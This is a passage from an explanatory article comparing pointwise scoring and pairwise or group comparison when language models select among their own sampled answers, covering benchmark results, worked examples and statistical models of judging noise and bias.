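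The other three group trials went much worse. A mean of 2.60 over 20 trials gives a total of 52, and the seventeen grades of 1 or 2 add up to 34 at most, so the remaining three grades averaged at least 6. Bad luck in the grouping could explain this. If the three other responses in the group are drawn at random from the rest of the pool, all of them will also give 576 about 14% of the time, or roughly three times in 20, and the judge then has no other answer to consider. This is only a guess, because Buvanesh and colleagues do not report which groups produced the high grades.

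This example was chosen to illustrate the benefit of comparison, and it suits comparison unusually well. The wrong solution omits a case that the competing answer includes, so the judge doesn't have to find the missing case on its own.

### How strong is the evidence for this explanation?

The idea that models do better when told where to look comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of task, such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, found the exact step or correctly reported no mistake 52.9% of the time. People without special expertise marked the mistakes on four of the five tasks and agreed with each other almost perfectly.

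The researchers then told PaLM 2 which step was faulty. The model went back to that step, wrote a different one, and continued from there. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the researchers picked the step at random.

This evidence is about repairing a solution, so Zhao and colleagues stretch it somewhat by applying it to judging. The procedure discarded the original step and drew up to eight replacements to get a different one, so PaLM 2 never had to determine whether the original was wrong. A judge that finds where two samples disagree still has to determine which one is right.

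Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested something closer to the judge's task. They gave six models an incorrect math solution and asked for the first wrong step. In some trials, the prompt also contained a correct solution. In others, the model first rewrote the correct solution to follow the incorrect one as closely as possible, then used that version for comparison. The results below are for three of the models on the harder of two test sets, where random guessing would find the step 9.5% of the time.

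| Model | Incorrect solution only | With a correct solution | With a correct version that follows the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

A second solution helped all six models on this test set, though even Llama and GPT-4o still missed the error more than half the time. The last column depends on how well the model does the rewriting. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often copied the original mistake and then added false steps to reach the known answer. On the easier test set, that model did worse with either kind of help than with none.

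The best predictor of whether a model found the error was how closely the second solution matched the incorrect one. Whether the model could solve the problem itself hardly mattered. Comparison should therefore be most useful when two samples take the same steps until one goes wrong. If the samples use unrelated methods, the model may be able to compare only their final answers. A model comparing its own samples will probably gain less than in this experiment, where the second solution was known to be correct, because neither of its samples is guaranteed to be.

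Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, turned the search for disagreements into an explicit procedure. A model writes three solutions, breaks each into claims, and matches up claims about the same quantity. Where two claims conflict, a separate judge works out that point without seeing the final answers or the result of the vote. If the judge rejects a claim that the majority answer depends on, the first model solves the problem again with that evidence; otherwise, the majority answer is kept.

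One example is a word problem in which 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return, and 60 more leave. The task is to find how many come back when all the bees still outside return. The three sampled answers were 90, 15 and 75. None had a majority, so the tie-break selected the earliest, 90. That solution added 30 and 60 but left out the 15 bees that had already returned, while another calculated $(30-15)+60=75$. The judge independently worked out the number still outside, and the new solution gave the correct answer, 75.

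With Qwen2.5-7B writing the solutions, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose only slightly, from 72.09% for the vote to 72.74% for the procedure. Out of 4,868 questions, the procedure corrected 63 wrong answers and changed 29 right ones to wrong. A larger model did the judging, so some of the gain may come from its greater ability. In a smaller test on 160 questions, the full procedure got 118 right, a version without the map of how claims depend on each other got 117, and the vote got 116. Those differences are too small to show which part of the procedure helps.

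A judge can also notice the faulty part of an answer and still misjudge it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a programming task to merge intervals that touch. The winning program also merged intervals with a gap between them, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge correctly described what the faulty line did but cited it as a reason for a perfect score, because it had misunderstood what "touching" meant. Comparing the program with one that treated the gap differently would have drawn attention to the same line, but the judge might well have preferred the faulty version.

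### When comparison has little to work with

A judge needs a pair with one correct and one incorrect sample to pick out a correct answer by comparison. The invented pool of eight answers contains 28 possible pairs, and only 15 are of this kind. In six others, both samples give the same wrong answer, 18. The judge has no contradiction to check in those six pairs, and it may even treat the agreement as confirmation.

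The problem is worse when correct samples are rare. If only one of 128 samples is correct and the judge grades them in groups of four, 31 of the 32 groups contain only wrong answers. The best-written sample in one of those groups can earn a high grade just because it looks better than the other three. In the competition example from the previous section, only one of 200 samples was correct, and the judge found it by grading each sample alone.

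Larger groups are more likely to include a correct sample, but they give the judge more to read. In the tests of universal self-consistency, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell when the group grew from 8 samples to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model handled the longer prompt poorly and was not good at counting. Buvanesh and colleagues found that groups of eight produced more systematic error than smaller groups when the samples were programs, though not on every kind of task.

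Moshkov and colleagues report that GenSelect became unstable when the pool held more than 32 samples. Each prompt held at most 16 summaries, so for pools larger than 16 they drew several sets of 16, had the judge pick a winner from each, and took a vote among eight such picks. They attribute the instability to the whole pool no longer fitting in one prompt.

If a pool of 64 samples contains one correct answer, a random set of 16 includes it a quarter of the time. Across eight such sets, a perfect judge would pick it about twice, so it could easily lose the final vote. The later version of GenSelect handled 64 samples without this problem because it compared the winners of the first round in a second round. However, Moshkov and colleagues saw diminishing returns as prompts grew longer.

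GenSelect, like any forced choice, also requires the judge to name a winner even if it has found an error in every solution. One remedy is to grade the winner on its own and reject it if the grade is low. This takes only one more call, but it brings back the weaknesses of pointwise scoring. If the wrong solution to the tournament problem had won because every sample in its group answered 576, it would almost certainly have scored 10 on the extra check.

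## What happens when both methods judge the same answers

Several teams have had a model judge its own answers both ways. Comparing answers usually led to better picks than scoring each one alone, but the size of the advantage depended on how much judging the researchers allowed when scoring. The advantage was largest in tests where the model scored each answer only once.

Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on programming, mathematics and software repair. In *CAPS*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests and added a way of choosing which samples to compare that uses less compute. Buvanesh and colleagues let the pointwise judge grade each sample more than once and gave every method the same monetary budget.

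| Study | Samples per problem | Grades per sample when scoring alone | Calls for comparing | What both methods shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, main tests | 16 | 1 | up to 48 | the pool |
| Singh and colleagues, 64-call test | 32 for scoring, 16 for comparing | 1 | 48 | total number of calls |
| Lin and colleagues | 16 | 1 | about 18 or 48 | the pool |
| Buvanesh and colleagues | 128 | up to about 3 | varies | the pool and the cost in dollars |

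### One grade against several comparisons

Singh and colleagues used nearly identical prompts for the two methods, both with the 1-to-10 scale described earlier. For each problem, the model either graded each of its 16 samples once or made at most 48 comparisons, in a tournament that determined which samples it compared.

| Benchmark | Problems | Gain from comparing, GPT-OSS-20B | Gain from comparing, Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
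|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 165 | 7.3 points (66.1% to 73.3%) | 6.7 points (39.4% to 46.1%) |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 279 | 8.6 points | 4.3 points |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 10.0 points | 6.7 points |

The mathematics gains rest on the least evidence, though they look the most impressive. This version of HMMT, the Harvard–MIT tournament, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. One model gained three problems and the other gained two. On CodeContests, comparing answers led to 12 more solved problems with GPT-OSS-20B and 11 more with Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

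In slides for the ICML 2026 conference, Singh and colleagues argue that using the same scale for both methods isolates the effect of comparing. The shared scale does remove one difference, but the methods still use different numbers of calls. Grading 16 samples takes 16 calls, and the judge reads each sample once. Making 48 comparisons takes three times as many calls, and the judge reads each sample six times on average, so some of the gain could come from the extra readings.

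Singh and colleagues also tested the methods with 64 calls each, including those used to write the programs. Pointwise scoring used 32 calls to write programs and 32 to grade them. Comparison used 16 to write programs and 48 to compare them. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on the programming benchmarks was about 33% for scoring and 45% for comparison.

That is a large difference, but the test gives the pointwise judge more programs to grade when better grades would help more. If most programs already get a 10, another 16 mainly add to the tie. The same 64 calls would be better used to write 16 programs, grade each one three times and average the grades. Equal calls also do not guarantee equal compute, since each comparison involves reading two programs, while the pointwise method involves writing 16 extra ones.

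The tie-break is less of a concern because the samples are independent draws, so giving ties to the earliest one is fair over a whole benchmark. But under this rule, a judge that gives every sample a 10 will score exactly the same as a single attempt.

In some of the examples, the two methods differ in a way that tie-breaking can't explain. On one problem about a string of zeros and ones, only one of 16 programs was correct. It got an 8 when graded alone, while a wrong program got a 10. In the tournament, the correct program won all its comparisons.

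The comparison tournament ranked the only correct program last on the problem described earlier, where all 16 programs got a 10 and the correct one happened to come first. The winning program counted how many times a number appeared across all stretches of a list, when the task was to count how many stretches contained it.

### Choosing a software patch

SWE-bench Lite contains 300 issues reported in popular Python projects on GitHub. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, wrote eight patches for each issue and then had to pick one. It could read the issue report and the patches, but not the rest of the project, and could not run any code.

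Taking the first patch resolved 79 of the 300 issues (26.3%), pointwise scoring resolved 85 (28.3%), and comparison resolved 100 (33.3%). Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the small gain from scoring could be luck. Comparison's 15-issue lead over scoring is less likely to be luck, because both methods chose from the same patches.

Scoring probably helped so little because the scores saturated, leaving patches tied. In three of the five examples that Singh and colleagues give from this test, the pointwise judge chose the first patch and ranked the rest almost in numerical order. Ties would produce that pattern if the earliest patch won each one.

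One bug report described a crash when a user saved a figure with a movable legend, and added that movable annotations caused the same error. The pointwise judge picked a patch that changed only legends, while the pairwise judge picked one that resolved the issue by changing the code shared by legends and annotations. On another report, the pairwise judge chose an elaborate patch across two files that introduced new errors, possibly because a longer patch can look more thorough next to a short one. The pointwise judge chose a short patch that worked.

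The choice of judging method can also affect recursive self-aggregation, a longer procedure in which a model repeatedly merges groups of its own solutions into new ones. Singh and colleagues tried this on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, and had the model judge the 16 solutions after every second round and keep the best eight. When the model compared solutions, accuracy reached 93.3%, or 28 problems, in less time than merging alone took to reach a similar result. Progress was slower with pointwise scoring than with no judging at all.

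### Four models and five benchmarks

Lin and colleagues tested four open models on three programming benchmarks and two mathematics contests, for a total of 20 settings. Their pointwise judge graded each sample once at temperature zero, and they broke ties at random. They compared this method with the tournament from Singh and colleagues and with their own cascade, which uses less compute. In the cascade, the judge first compares short excerpts, then reads full solutions only for the samples that remain.

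Both kinds of comparison beat pointwise scoring in all 20 settings. Average accuracy was 37.7% for the first sample, 40.6% for scoring, 46.5% for the tournament and 48.2% for the cascade. Eight of the settings are 30-problem contests, though, and with Qwen3-4B-Instruct the cascade beat scoring by just one problem on each contest. In the 12 programming settings, the cascade beat scoring by 4.1 to 11.8 points.

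A single grade recovered little of the headroom. The table gives the share recovered on LiveCodeBench v5, the largest of the benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Recovered by one grade | Recovered by the tournament | Recovered by the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 47.0% | 15% | 41% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 35.3% | 58.1% | 12% | 31% | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 36.9% | 56.3% | 15% | 43% | 76% |
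| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.8% | 73.5% | 13% | 36% | 50% |

The cascade also uses roughly as much compute as pointwise scoring. It normally takes 18 calls, and scoring takes 16. Lin and colleagues measured an average solution at about 4,000 tokens, an excerpt at about 250 and the instructions at about 500. At those lengths, the judge reads roughly 93,000 tokens per problem in the cascade, 72,000 in pointwise scoring and 408,000 in the tournament. These figures exclude the judge's output, but they suggest that comparison can beat a single grade per sample with only a little more input.

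On mathematics tasks, the cascade uses agreement among samples as well as judging. It first merges samples that have the same final answer, then uses the size of each group to decide which answers to compare and to break ties. This step almost never applies to programs, so the programming results are a cleaner test of judging.

The exact numbers should be read with caution. On the same 165 CodeContests problems, with the same model and pool size, pointwise scoring with GPT-OSS-20B reached 24.5% in the tests by Lin and colleagues and 66.1% in those by Singh and colleagues. A gap that large must come from something other than the judging method. Lin and colleagues also ran each experiment three times with the same random seeds, so the repeated runs are a poor measure of how much the results would vary.

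Another result is hard to reconcile with the rest. When Lin and colleagues had Qwen3-14B compare 48 randomly chosen pairs, accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 rose only from 50.7% to 52.4%. The comparisons should have helped more, because there were about six per sample and the same judge, in the tournament, was right about 76.5% of the pairs with one correct and one incorrect program. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, random pairing with GPT-OSS-20B reached 72.5% on this benchmark, less than four points behind the tournament.

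*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a knockout among eight samples in which each verifier considers one aspect of two solutions and votes for the better one. The verifiers are separate, so this isn't strictly self-verification. The knockout gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject, compared with alternatives that included having verifiers approve or reject each sample alone. With the same number of verifiers, each one votes seven times in a knockout and eight times when judging samples alone, so the knockout's advantage did not come from using more calls.

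### Do harder problems gain more?

Singh and colleagues report the largest gains on hard problems. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench v6, the tournament raised accuracy on hard problems from 40.2% to 63.9%, and on medium ones by 15.4 points. A single attempt already solved 99.3% of the easy ones. These gains are measured against a single attempt, so they include any gain that pointwise scoring would also have produced.

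Lin and colleagues give figures for both methods on the same benchmark, using Qwen3-14B.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 70.5% | 48.2% | 20.3% |
| One grade per sample | 74.1% | 50.5% | 21.3% |
| Tournament | 81.8% | 55.9% | 23.5% |
| Cascade | 82.8% | 56.5% | 23.8% |

In the paper's figures, the gap between judging and not judging narrows as problems get harder, although the paper describes it as widening. The tournament beats scoring by 7.7 points on easy problems and 2.2 points on hard ones.

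The two results are probably consistent, because selection helps only on mixed problems, where some of the model's answers are correct and others are wrong. If a model solves nearly every easy problem, most of its mixed problems are harder ones. A model that fails many easy problems has more to gain on those, and its samples for hard problems may include no correct answer. The official difficulty label is therefore a poor guide to where comparison will help, and the model's own pass@1 and pass@N are better guides.

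### Comparing only the finalists

Zhao and colleagues tested adding comparison to scoring. As described earlier, the model scored 200 sampled answers per question and compared the highest-scoring ones in pairs only when their scores were nearly equal.

| Test set | Questions | Majority vote | Scores alone | Scores, then comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 |
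| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024, second exam | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, checking answers separately thousands of times per question did slightly worse than choosing the most common answer, but adding comparisons between answers put the procedure ahead of that baseline. The three highest scores averaged nearly 90%, so the judge accepted its leading candidates almost every time, and the scores stayed close together near the top of the scale despite the repeated checks.

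Pointwise scoring used far more calls here than in the other studies, and comparing three finalists added at most 300 calls. Comparison is therefore unlikely to have helped only because scoring had too few calls overall.

But the finalists' scores were still noisy. For a true acceptance rate of 90%, an average of 50 verdicts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{50}}\approx 4.2\ \text{points},$$

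and the comparisons took place only when the leaders were within five points of each other. Many of those near-ties could have been samples of quite different quality whose scores landed close together by chance. The obvious control would spend the same 300 calls on 100 more verdicts for each finalist, and the experiment did not include it. Each figure also comes from a single run, so the extra AIME question means very little.

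### A test built from hard leftovers

Zhao and colleagues also built a benchmark that tests judging directly. Each entry has a question, a correct response and an incorrect one. In the scoring task, the judge gets one response and labels it correct or incorrect. In the comparison task, it gets both and picks the correct one.

Scoring and comparison accuracy are not directly comparable, but there is a simple way to put them on the same footing. Suppose a judge accepts a share $a$ of correct responses and rejects a share $r$ of incorrect ones. If it judges the two responses separately, picks the one it accepts and tosses a coin when the verdicts match, it will choose correctly with probability

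$$\frac{a+r}{2}.$$

The fourth column below shows this figure, which can be set against the comparison accuracy in the last column.

| Judge | Accepts correct responses | Rejects incorrect responses | Chooses correctly by separate scoring | Chooses correctly by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
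| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |

Comparison clearly beats scoring each response alone for only one of the five models. It makes almost no difference for three, and GPT-4o did worse than chance when it saw both responses. This is surprising, since the comparison prompt also suggested looking for places where the responses disagreed.

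These percentages do not describe a typical pool of answers, because Zhao and colleagues picked the entries by hand from hard cases left over from their own experiments. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the responses, so none of the judges was assessing its own work. The models are also old, from 2024 and early 2025. The benchmark does show that comparing two answers is not enough if the judge cannot work out which one is right.

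### When the pointwise judge can grade again

Buvanesh and colleagues come closest to the test missing from the earlier studies. They used the pointwise method from Singh and colleagues but graded each sample several times and averaged the grades. They compared this with the tournament and with joint grading in random groups of four. All three methods judged pools of 128 samples, with a judging budget equivalent to three pointwise grades per sample.

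The compute measure included the original samples and the text the judge read and wrote. This is better than counting calls, because a call with four solutions takes more compute than a call with one. The models were GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions.

On the 131 programming problems of LiveCodeBench v6, all three methods reached a similar peak accuracy, but with GPT-OSS-20B, groups of four matched the better of the other two methods at 18% lower cost.

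This considerably weakens the case for using comparison to pick programs. With GPT-OSS-20B on the same benchmark, Lin and colleagues measured 58.2% for a single grade and 64.1% for the tournament. In the experiment where the pointwise judge could average a few grades, comparison had no similar lead. That experiment also used a larger pool of answers, but the most likely explanation is that much of the tournament's lead came from allowing the pointwise judge only one grade.

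Comparison also led on the other tasks, HMMT and a set of 100 reasoning puzzles. Comparing answers in groups of four reached a peak accuracy 2 to 7 points higher than the better alternative, and therefore at least that much higher than pointwise scoring. It also matched the better alternative's peak for 17% to 41% less money.

The HMMT result again rests on 30 problems, so even a seven-point difference would be only about two problems. Repeating the judging 20 times reduces the effect of luck in any one run, but it can't show whether another 30 problems would give the same result. The puzzles provide a somewhat broader test.

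The tournament problem from the previous section suggests why mathematics might differ. GPT-OSS-20B almost always gave the wrong answer a 10 when judging it alone, so averaging three grades would almost never have exposed the mistake. Showing the model the competing answer usually exposed it. Mistakes in programs may more often be ones that a judge catches on one reading and misses on the next, in which case repeated grading would help. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

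### Groups of one, two, four and eight

Buvanesh and colleagues also varied how many samples the judge saw at once, trying one, two, four and eight while keeping the grouping random. They tested both models on HMMT and LiveCodeBench v6. They measured ranking error, the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the incorrect sample scores at least as high as the correct one.

Grading each answer alone produced more systematic error, which persists however many times the judge repeats the grading, than grading answers together. This was true for both programs and mathematics, so comparison can improve a ranking even where the final choice is about equally accurate. The final choice depends only on which answer ranks first, and many of the pairs that comparison puts in the right order may be further down the ranking.

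Larger groups also made the scores steadier on the same budget. Grading 128 samples once takes 128 calls when the judge sees them one at a time and 16 when it sees them in groups of eight. The judge reads every solution either way, but with groups it writes only one analysis per group. This leaves room for more rounds of grading, so each sample's score averages more grades.

The benefit did not keep growing with group size. The rise in systematic error with groups of eight on programs, mentioned earlier, appeared with both models. Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that comparing so many solutions in one prompt may be harder. They chose four as a compromise, but they tested only two models and two benchmarks, which is too few to establish that four is the best size elsewhere. The best size could be larger or smaller for solutions much longer than these programs, or for a judge that handles long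 prompts better.

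## Noise that averages out and error that does not

Some of a judge's mistakes vary from run to run, and averaging several runs reduces them. Others recur in every run, so averaging does not remove them. Comparing answers could reduce both kinds, but repeated scoring can reduce only the first. This may be why scoring each sample a few more times matched comparison on programming but not on mathematics.

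Statisticians studied the choice between scoring and comparing long before language models did any judging. Their judges were people.

### Scoring and comparing with human raters

A score carries more information than a comparison. A rating on a 100-point scale can take 100 values, while naming the better of two items gives a single bit. Subtracting one rating from another also gives a comparison. By the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing data cannot add information to it, so it might seem that ratings can never do worse than comparisons.

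Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, argued that the conclusion is wrong because people do not compare two items by rating each one and subtracting. A direct comparison is a separate observation that may contain less noise. They tested this by giving each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Some workers gave a number for every item, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number.

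The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how often each group put a pair in the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error. The table shows the five tasks with known answers, using figures from a follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

| Task | Errors when workers compared directly | Errors when workers gave numbers |
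|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |

Direct comparison had the lower error rate on all five tasks, although the difference was small on some. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the 2014 paper gave the same error rates for comparing but higher ones for most of the scoring tasks, including 46% for distances.

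The researchers also combined the answers of five workers at a time on three of the tasks. Comparisons produced a better ranking on all three. On distances, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.547 for comparisons and 0.085 for scores. Scores gave slightly more accurate estimates of the number of spelling mistakes, the task where the two error rates were closest. Choosing one answer from a pool depends on the ranking, so ranking quality is more relevant here than the accuracy of the estimates.

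### When less noise makes up for less information

Two standard models describe noisy comparisons. Both give each item $i$ a hidden quality $w_i$ and say that

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=F\!\left(\frac{w_i-w_j}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise in a comparison. In the Thurstone model, $F$ is $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution. In the Bradley–Terry model, $F(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. If the better item leads by exactly $\sigma$, it wins 84% of the time in the Thurstone model and 73% in the Bradley–Terry model. Adding 5 to every quality changes nothing in either model, so comparisons can reveal how far apart items are but not whether they are all good or all bad.

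The matching model for scores says that a score equals the item's quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Suppose there are $d$ items and $n$ judgements, spread evenly. Shah and colleagues calculated the average squared error that the best possible method can guarantee in the worst case. For scores it is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. For comparisons in the Thurstone model it lies between $b_\ell\, d\sigma^2/n$ and $b_u\, d\sigma^2/n$, where $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ do not depend on $n$ or $d$. It follows that

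$$\text{comparing wins if } b_u\sigma^2<\sigma_c^2,\qquad \text{scoring wins if } b_\ell\sigma^2>\sigma_c^2.$$

The theory does not determine which method is better between those two conditions, a wide range where most real judges will fall. In the 2014 paper, $b_u=5/\kappa^2$ and $b_\ell=0.0008\kappa$, with $\kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma))$ when all the qualities lie between $-B$ and $B$. Even at the largest possible $\kappa$, one quarter, comparing is certain to win only if scoring is about nine times as noisy, and scoring is certain to win only if comparing is about 70 times as noisy. In the more ordinary case of $B=\sigma$, scoring would have to be about 100 times as noisy to guarantee a win for comparing.

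Shah and colleagues found that the choice between scoring and comparing depends on the noise in a single judgement, not on the number of items or judgements. They therefore suggest trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. A developer could do the same with a language model and a set of solved problems.

The evidence comes entirely from people, and two things may not carry over to language models. Workers finished the comparison tasks faster (for the circles, a median of 98 seconds instead of 181), partly because they gave one answer per pair instead of one per item. A language model has to read both solutions in full, so a comparison may take as much computation as two scores, or more. The theory also assumes that errors are independent across judgements. Five workers will probably make different mistakes, but a model that judges the same answer five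 times may repeat the same mistake.

### A grade in four parts

A simple invented model of grading separates the mistakes that averaging can fix from the ones it can't. Suppose that the $m$-th grade a judge gives to sample $i$, graded alone, is

$$g_{i,m}=q_i+a+b_i+\varepsilon_{i,m}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the sample's real quality. The offset $a$ is how generously the judge grades every answer to this question. The term $b_i$ is a grading error specific to one sample, such as when the judge never notices a mistake in it. The noise $\varepsilon_{i,m}$ varies from one grade to the next with standard deviation $\sigma$.

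The average of $M$ grades for sample $i$, minus the average for sample $j$, is

$$\bar g_i-\bar g_j=(q_i-q_j)+(b_i-b_j)+(\bar\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon_j).$$

The offset $a$ cancels. A judge that scores every answer to a question two points too high will pick the same winner as a strict judge, even though it grades each answer alone. The noise in the difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/M}$, so it shrinks as the number of grades $M$ grows. The sample-specific error does not depend on $M$, so more grades do not reduce it.

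If a correct sample deserves three points more than an incorrect one, but the judge overrates the incorrect one by four, the incorrect sample leads by one point on average. With few grades, noise will sometimes put the correct sample ahead. Averaging more grades reduces the noise but not the one-point lead, so the judge picks the incorrect sample more consistently.

The tournament problem with the answer 1/576 is almost purely a case of error that does not average out. GPT-OSS-20B nearly always gave the wrong solution a 10 when grading it alone, so the scores had almost no noise. The score fell only when the prompt also included competing solutions, which changed $b_i$.

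The shared offset can be large. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the grades. Across all the answers, the grades correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference scores, but at only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average. Picking the top-graded answer to each prompt recovered 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick.

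In a smaller test with five judges, Landesberg rescaled the grades to fit the reference scores better while keeping the grades in the same order. The overall correlation improved by about 23% on average, while the recovered share fell by 0.3 percentage points. A judge can therefore appear much better calibrated without choosing better answers. The answers came from several versions of Llama models, so these figures describe how judges grade other models' text, not how they grade their own.

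### Do separate grades lack a common scale?

As mentioned earlier, Singh and colleagues claim that they do. Their claim rests on a property of choice models such as Bradley–Terry. They write that these models identify the hidden qualities only up to monotonic transformations, meaning that any rescaling that keeps the order would fit the data equally well.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, it describes a limit on what comparisons can reveal, not on what grades can. (In the version of the model that Shah and colleagues analyse, where the noise level is known, the only ambiguity is a constant added to every quality.) Second, picking the best sample requires only the samples' order, which a monotonic transformation preserves.

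Scores are hard to compare when different judges grade different items on different scales. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe a lenient reviewer who always gives scores between 0.6 and 1 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. If each reviews one paper, the lenient reviewer's paper always gets the higher score. They proved that the scores still contain some information, because a rule can use them to pick the better paper more often than a coin toss would, whatever scales the reviewers use. The rule usually favors the paper with the higher score but sometimes reverses the order at random, and it does so less often when the gap between the scores is large. The problem is much easier when one model grades all of its own samples.

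The argument is stronger if the model's strictness changes from call to call. The noise in a grade then has a part that depends on the call, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and a remainder with variance $\sigma_r^2$. The variance of the difference between two averaged grades is

$$\frac{2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_r^2)}{M}\ \text{in separate calls},\qquad \frac{2\sigma_r^2}{M}\ \text{in shared calls},$$

because two samples in the same call face the same strictness and it cancels. If the two parts are equally large, grading the samples together needs half as many rounds to reach the same precision. That is a real advantage, but separate grading can catch up by repeating more often.

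The upper limit of the scale causes more serious errors. Suppose a judge scoring out of 10 would normally give two samples a 7 and a 9, but is three points too generous on this question. The scores would rise to 10 and 12, but the scale stops at 10, so both samples get a 10. The shared offset no longer cancels, because the limit has removed the difference between the two scores.

Averaging repeated grades can partly undo this if the judge's grades vary. With two points of noise added to each grade before the cut-off, and ignoring rounding, the average grades would be about 9.2 and 9.8. The order is right again, but the gap has shrunk from 2 points to 0.6, so separating the samples takes many more grades. If the judge gives both samples a 10 every time, more grades won't separate them.

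How often this happens depends on the judge. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of answers to research-level mathematics questions, compared several models' grades on a 1-to-10 scale. Qwen3-235B-A22B's grades were heavily concentrated near 10, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used much more of the scale. GPT-OSS-20B's grades can still hit the ceiling on a particular question, as they did on the tournament problem.

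Landesberg tested whether direct comparison can recover differences between answers that are lost in separate grading. On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5's separate grades tied 59.8% of the time, while its direct comparisons tied 3.9% of the time. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied grades, one answer had a better reference score, and GPT-5 picked that answer 78.5% of the time when it compared the two directly. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart even though it had given them the same grade.

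But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a fixed token budget, Landesberg found that comparing every pair did worse than grading each answer alone.

### How much does a judge disagree with itself?

Repeating the same judgement many times measures noise directly. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's majority verdict for that pair. For eight of the 29 pairs, that share was more than 20% for each model.

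He deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so the figures are probably higher than they would be for a mix of clearly good and bad answers. On average, the majority vote needed 11 repetitions to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. Repetition identifies the response the model picks most often, which may be the worse one. If a model picks the worse response in 80% of its comparisons, a majority vote over 11 comparisons will choose that response almost every time.

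Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score pairs of successful and failed agent runs on Terminal-Bench 2. Increasing the number of evaluations from one to 16 raised the share of pairs it ordered correctly from 74.7% to 77.4%. This small gain suggests that random noise caused only a minor part of the errors.

With 16 evaluations, the successful run's average lead was only 0.8 times the standard deviation of the lead across pairs. Averaging 16 independent evaluations cuts the variance of random noise to one-sixteenth, so most of the remaining spread probably came from the runs themselves. Some runs succeeded or failed much more clearly than others, and some probably misled the judge every time.

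Having the judge use three criteria also helped, raising accuracy to 78.3% from between 75.2% and 76.4% with any one of them alone. If each criterion leads the judge to misjudge different runs, combining them can reduce the sample-specific error $b_i$, which repeating one criterion cannot do.

### Splitting ranking error into two parts

Buvanesh and colleagues measured the two kinds of mistake separately. For each pair of a correct sample $i$ and an incorrect sample $j$, let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that the judging procedure scores the incorrect one at least as high. With $C$ correct and $W$ incorrect samples in the pool, the expected ranking error is

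$$\frac{1}{CW}\sum_{i,\,j}p_{ij}=\frac{1}{CW}\sum_{i,\,j}\Big[\underbrace{p_{ij}^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}_{\text{variance}}\Big].$$

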